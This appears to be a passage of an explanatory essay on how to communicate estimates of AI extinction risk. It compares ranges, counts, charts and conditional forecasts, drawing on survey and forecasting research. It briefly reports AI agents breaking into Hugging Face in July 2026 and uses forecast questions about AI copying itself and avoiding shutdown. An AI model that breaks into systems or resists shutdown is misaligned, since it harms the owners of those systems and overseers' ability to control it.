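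Republicans and Democrats may also judge a speaker's motives differently, and so react differently to the same warning. Engagious did not ask why company leaders' warnings convinced liberals but not conservatives. Conservatives may have suspected a sales pitch, or they may have been sceptical of catastrophe whoever predicted it. Researchers could test this by attributing the same 10% estimate to a company leader, a former employee, a Republican senator and a Democratic senator, and telling half of each group about the speaker's financial interest. If the disclosure lowered respondents' estimates only when the speaker was the company leader, and by more among Republicans, suspicion of the motive would explain some of the gap. If Republicans instead raised their estimates only when the speaker was the Republican senator, they would be following their party.

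## Which formats help people hold accurate beliefs

A good format for stating a probability helps listeners understand what the speaker believes, including the event, the deadline and how sure the speaker is. It also leads them to trust the speaker as much as the evidence deserves, which may be less than they did before. Ideally it brings their own estimates closer to the truth, though researchers can check that only when the outcome is known soon enough. The format that changes listeners' estimates most isn't necessarily the best one. For example, a frightening story could raise someone's estimate from 11% to 40% without leaving them better informed.

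### Ranges and admitted doubt

Experts often leave out their uncertainty for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this fear is justified in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

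Combining the four online experiments gives these effects, in standard deviations, compared with the bare estimate:

| Outcome | Doubt given as a range | Doubt given in words |
|---|---|---|
| The number seems uncertain | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range made a number seem less certain, as it should, and barely reduced trust in the source. Describing the uncertainty in words reduced trust more. People's reactions hardly changed when the researchers halved or doubled the range, or wrote "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. This suggests that the words didn't reduce trust just by hiding how small the error was, about 5% either way.

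In the fifth experiment, run on the BBC News website in October 2019, readers of a real article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The 1,531 readers who answered questions found the rate a little less certain when they saw the range, but they trusted the number and the statisticians just as much. The word "estimated" made no clear difference there, and in an earlier experiment it did not make the figure seem any less certain. When a researcher says "I estimate 10%", people may therefore not realize that the figure is uncertain.

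Giving a central figure with a range also helps. In the third experiment, people trusted a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000 about as much when it came with a range of 17,000 to 215,000 as when it came alone. Giving only the range lowered trust in the number by about a third of a standard deviation. Hinton's "10–20%" is a range without a central figure.

These were all facts about the past or present that someone could in principle have counted. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in several countries. Ranges slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in the source. In a follow-up, the effects were similarly small for estimates of future figures.

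*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) describes an experiment in which Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues told 1,174 American adults that scientists expect the sea to rise about four feet in a century. When the message added that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven, the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher. This is consistent with the finding of Løhre and colleagues that wide intervals suggest an uncertain forecaster, because they compared wide ranges with narrow ones, while Howe and colleagues compared a range with no range.

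Half of the participants then read that storm surges could worsen the damage "in unpredictable ways". The share with high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower among them than among people who saw only the four-foot estimate. Both differences are rough because, if the sample was split evenly, about 196 people saw each combination of messages, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups of that size can be as large as ten points. But the pattern was the same across parties and levels of education, and it fits the results for uncertainty expressed in words.

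Uncertainty about AI extinction is mostly like uncertainty about storm surges, because nobody knows what the upper and lower limits of the range should be. A speaker who admits this will probably lose some trust. That makes the speaker less persuasive, but I think it helps listeners hold accurate beliefs, since they should give an extinction estimate less weight than a sea-level forecast.

#### Separating chance from ignorance

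Two experts can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, so a reasonable guess at the chance of rolling a star is one in three. The true chance could be as low as one in six (17%), if none of the unseen sides has a star, or as high as four in six (67%), if all of them do. Lohn calls the lower figure "belief" and the higher one "plausibility", and the gap between them measures your ignorance.

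Lohn splits an expert's view in the same way into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. In Lohn's examples, the probability the expert states is

C ÷ (C + N)

An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 would state a 25% chance of catastrophe. So would an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, who knows almost nothing. A policymaker should treat the two quite differently, and Lohn suggests telling them apart by asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

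Lohn's brief makes a proposal but does not test it on listeners. One problem is that the second expert would have to call catastrophe 99.7% "plausible". Since some people take "possible" to mean an even chance, many would probably hear this as near-certainty. The two questions seem more useful to the public than the numbers.

### Counts, charts and comparisons

Doctors often have to combine several probabilities, and most people do this better with counts than with percentages. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer, a scan detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. Few people can work out from these percentages how likely a woman with a positive scan is to have cancer. In counts, 10 women in 1,000 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, along with about 95 of the 990 healthy women. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%. In 1995 the psychologists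 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people solved 46% of such problems with counts and 16% with percentages.

Counts have less of an advantage over percentages when people have only a single probability to understand. In a trial published in 2011, Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz gave nearly 3,000 American adults the benefits and harms of drugs in several formats. Participants understood percentages slightly better than counts.

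Counts can also frighten people without informing them. In 2000 Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 21% refused when they read that patients like this one have a 20% chance of committing violence, and 41% refused when they read that 20 of every 100 such patients would do so. The count probably made them picture the twenty violent patients. In 2011 Stefania Pighin and colleagues found that people see "1 in 12" as a bigger risk than "10 in 120". If that carries over, the superforecasters' 0.38% may sound more alarming as "1 in 260".

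An icon chart shows the whole group, for instance as a hundred small figures with ten coloured in. In a 2005 study, Angela Fagerlin, Catharine Wang and Peter Ubel had people choose between two heart treatments after reading success rates and patients' stories. The stories influenced people much less when an icon chart accompanied the rates. Icon charts would be useful for communicating AI risk, where a vivid scenario can easily influence people more than a probability.

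The figures on a medical chart stand for patients, and researchers have counted real ones. It is harder to decide what the figures on an AI chart should stand for. On a chart of Hubinger's 10% estimate, they would be a hundred imaginary versions of the next decade. The two charts would look identical, so a reader could easily mistake a judgement for a count.

Comparisons with familiar risks have the same problem. Kunreuther and colleagues found in their chemical-plant study that such comparisons help people tell small chances apart. But even for ordinary hazards, experts are poor at predicting which comparisons people will accept. A 1980s manual for chemical plant managers ranked comparisons from most to least acceptable. When Emilie Roth and colleagues asked the public to rate them in 1990, the ratings did not follow the manual's order.

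Comparing AI risk with a familiar risk can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. An American's chance of dying in a car accident is roughly 1 in 8,500 a year, and a 10% chance of extinction from AI within a decade is about 1 in 95 a year, so someone could say that AI is ninety times as dangerous as driving. But the driving figure comes from counting about 40,000 deaths a year, and putting the two side by side makes the AI figure look more reliable than it is.

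AI risk is also often compared to Russian roulette, because one round with a six-shot revolver carries a 17% chance of death, which is within Hinton's range. But the odds of Russian roulette are known, while AI is more like Lohn's die, with half of its sides unseen. It is fairer to compare an AI researcher's estimate with another judgement, such as a superforecaster's estimate.

### An asteroid whose odds rose and then collapsed

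In early 2025, astronomers publicly revised the probability that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on 22 December 2032, almost daily. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024. It was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. The probability had passed 1% by late January, and NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, a record for an object of that size. NASA's estimate fell below 0.3% within days and was 0.004% by 24 February.

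Anyone who saw only the headlines might think that astronomers had panicked and then backed down. In fact, the rise and the fall had the same cause. The asteroid's possible positions on the day formed a long, thin strip through space, and Earth lay inside it. If every point along the strip is equally likely, then

chance of impact ≈ width of Earth ÷ length of the strip

Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so a 1% chance corresponds to a strip about 1.3 million km long and a 3.1% chance to one about 410,000 km long. As new observations shortened the strip, Earth took up a larger share of it and the chance rose, until the strip no longer reached Earth and the chance dropped to almost nothing.

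The estimate's collapse was also the most likely outcome. If a 1% estimate is well calibrated, later estimates should average 1% too, so at most a third of asteroids at 1% should ever reach 3%, and about 97 in 100 of those should still miss. The 3.1% estimate was not a false alarm in any useful sense. Because the impact now won't happen, the estimate has an excellent Brier score of about 0.001.

The European Space Agency warned people that the figure would probably rise before it fell. This seems like a good way to protect trust, but there is little evidence on whether it worked, because no published survey appears to have measured trust in astronomers before and after.

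AI researchers can't revise their numbers in this way. NASA and the European agency worked from the same observations with similar methods, and their estimates peaked at 3.1% and 2.8%. Hubinger and LeCun can study the same AI systems and arrive at "over 10%" and "effectively zero". But a researcher can still copy the agency's warning by saying in advance which events would raise or lower their estimate, so that a later change looks like a response to new evidence rather than a change of mood.

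### Showing the whole spread

Listeners can't tell from one speaker's number whether other experts agree. One remedy is to show many estimates at once. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, people who saw only the median of 5% on the general extinction question wouldn't know that 47% of the answers were 10% or more.

A chart with one dot for each expert shows only part of the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts for forecasts about AI and measured how unsure each expert was. Disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Each dot therefore also needs a line to show that expert's range.

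Showing disagreement may also reduce trust. In a 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges usually had neutral or positive effects, while disagreement among scientists usually had negative ones. This gives campaigners a reason to quote only the median and sceptics a reason to quote only the disagreement. Someone who wants listeners to hold accurate beliefs should still show that experts disagree.

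A chart of experts' estimates can also mislead. If 47 of 100 figures are coloured in, readers may think the chance of extinction is 47%, so the caption has to state that each figure represents a researcher.

Showing only probabilities can also make experts seem more divided than they are. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents held both views. People who saw only the respondents' p(doom)s would miss that most of them agree researchers should be concerned.

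### Nearer events that can be scored

Listeners can't check a forecast of extinction, but they can check forecasts of events leading up to it if those forecasts are precise. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that a forecaster who was wrong can always claim that the event almost happened or will still happen.

A speaker can tie an extinction estimate to a nearer event with

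P(extinction) = P(event) × P(extinction if it happens) + P(no event) × P(extinction if it doesn't)

The best questions about nearer events are those that could plausibly go either way and whose answers would change the estimate a lot. Forecasters call this a question's value of information. To find such questions for *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have caused a serious loss of people's freedom, for instance by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

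Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answers would change their estimates. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. With only eight judges, "nine times" is very approximate, but it is plausible that the new questions are more informative, since people choose popular questions for interest. Even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths that society fails to respond to properly, had only 6.3% of the value of knowing whether AI will cause extinction. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction alongside four of the most informative events.

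Some nearer-term forecasts can already be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores forecasts on 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. On three tests of AI ability, AI models achieved results that subject experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

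Listeners therefore have less reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk to the AI experts' 3%. The main reason had been the superforecasters' better record on short-term questions, but they had no such advantage in this tournament. This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, since a person can underestimate progress and still judge the danger correctly.

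A forecast from the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues describe can soon be checked too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, superforecasters and the public all predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete three-to-four-hour software tasks with 80% success.

### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

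In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether long discussion would reduce disagreement about AI risk, as it should if people disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who study it. For eight weeks they debated on an online forum and held regular video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

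| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
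| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Participants' estimates changed very little, and argument did not cause all of the change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The project did better on mutual understanding. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched the other side's own account. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. However, they judged the match themselves, and because they did not test people's understanding beforehand, we can't tell how much of it came from the exchange.

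The table suggests that the two groups disagreed mostly about timing. Both expected very capable AI this century and thought serious harm quite likely within a thousand years, but the sceptics expected the world to change slowly. The worried group started its reasoning from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. It also gave more weight to arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics distrusted.

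#### Which questions explained the gap

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. These are four of the strongest candidates, with each group's median chance that the event happens and its median estimate of existential catastrophe in either case:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: estimate if yes / no | Worried: chance | Worried: estimate if yes / no |
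|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Major powers go to war | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |

The first question was the best for bringing the sides together, but it would be expected to narrow a typical pair's 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points, or about 5%. There is little room for a larger effect because a sceptic's estimate should already reflect the chance of being persuaded. Someone at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of news that would raise them to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

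Sceptics said that theoretical arguments had not changed their estimates but that a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would raise them. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was at least close to what they had in mind. Asking the same 22 people again would cost little and would show whether they changed their estimates as they predicted.

The second and third rows show that each group's answers also depended heavily on what people it trusted came to think. This may be sensible, since a respected colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence. It also means that a warning from outside the group will have limited effect, however well it is phrased.

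The project was small, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, so its results probably understate how much ordinary listeners would change their views. But experts normally change their views little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

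Discussion does not always bring people's estimates closer together. Before the Harvard event on AI risk, Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between how much people knew about the subject and how high their estimates were. Afterwards, people who had known less gave higher estimates than those who had known more.

#### Whether forecasting makes people more moderate

Forecasting tournaments require people to turn their opinions into probabilities, which are then scored. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested whether this also affects political attitudes. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), they argue that politics rewards stark claims, such as that Trump will either start a ruinous trade war or save American factory workers. A forecaster choosing between 30% and 40% can't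 talk like that. The idea is that examining their beliefs this way makes participants more moderate and leads them to see the other side as more moderate too.

Mellers and colleagues report evidence that taking part in forecasting tournaments moderates people's political attitudes. But people who volunteer to make forecasts for months are unusually willing to be proved wrong, so the effect may not extend to people who only read somebody else's forecast. A moderate attitude is also not necessarily accurate, and if the true chance of an AI catastrophe were 70%, the moderate position would be badly wrong. Tournaments reward accuracy, which seems to depend little on political views. In *Predicting progress*, a three-year tournament in which 520 people forecast trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels, ideology did little to explain who forecast well.

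### Four ways to say "my p(doom) is 10%"

A speaker could give a central figure and a range: "My best guess is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 if governments don't intervene, and I could defend anything from 2% to 30%. This is a judgement, and nobody can measure it." Experiments support giving both a central figure and a range, and naming the event and the period. The last sentence of the example expresses doubt in words, which made people trust sources somewhat less in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments. Those results are for unemployment figures, and applying them to an unprecedented event is a guess.

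A version in counts would be "Imagine a hundred ways the next ten years could go. In about ten of them, AI kills everyone." Medical studies have tested counts and icon charts, but with real patients rather than imaginary futures. Nobody seems to have tested whether listeners remember that the hundred futures are imaginary. Slovic's findings with clinicians also suggest that this version would feel more frightening than "10%". I would avoid this format for a single guess.

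The speaker could also include other people's estimates: "I say 10%. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, about half said 5% or less and nearly half said 10% or more." The survey figures are real, and people tend to average the numbers they hear. But the claim that listeners would treat this as a spread of opinion, and not as a sign that nobody knows anything, is an extrapolation.

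In the fourth version, the speaker says what would change their mind: "I think there is a one-in-five chance that by 2030 independent testers will find an AI that can copy itself and resist being shut down. If they do, my estimate goes up to 30%. If they don't, it falls to 5%." This implies a current estimate of 10%, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Forecasters have found questions like this informative, but no one has tried them on the public, and many people would find two conditional probabilities hard to follow. Counts might help for the same reason they help with cancer scans. Out of 100 futures, testers find such a system in 20, and AI kills everyone in 6 of those 20 and in 4 of the other 80. Of the four versions, only this one lets listeners check part of the speaker's reasoning by 2030.
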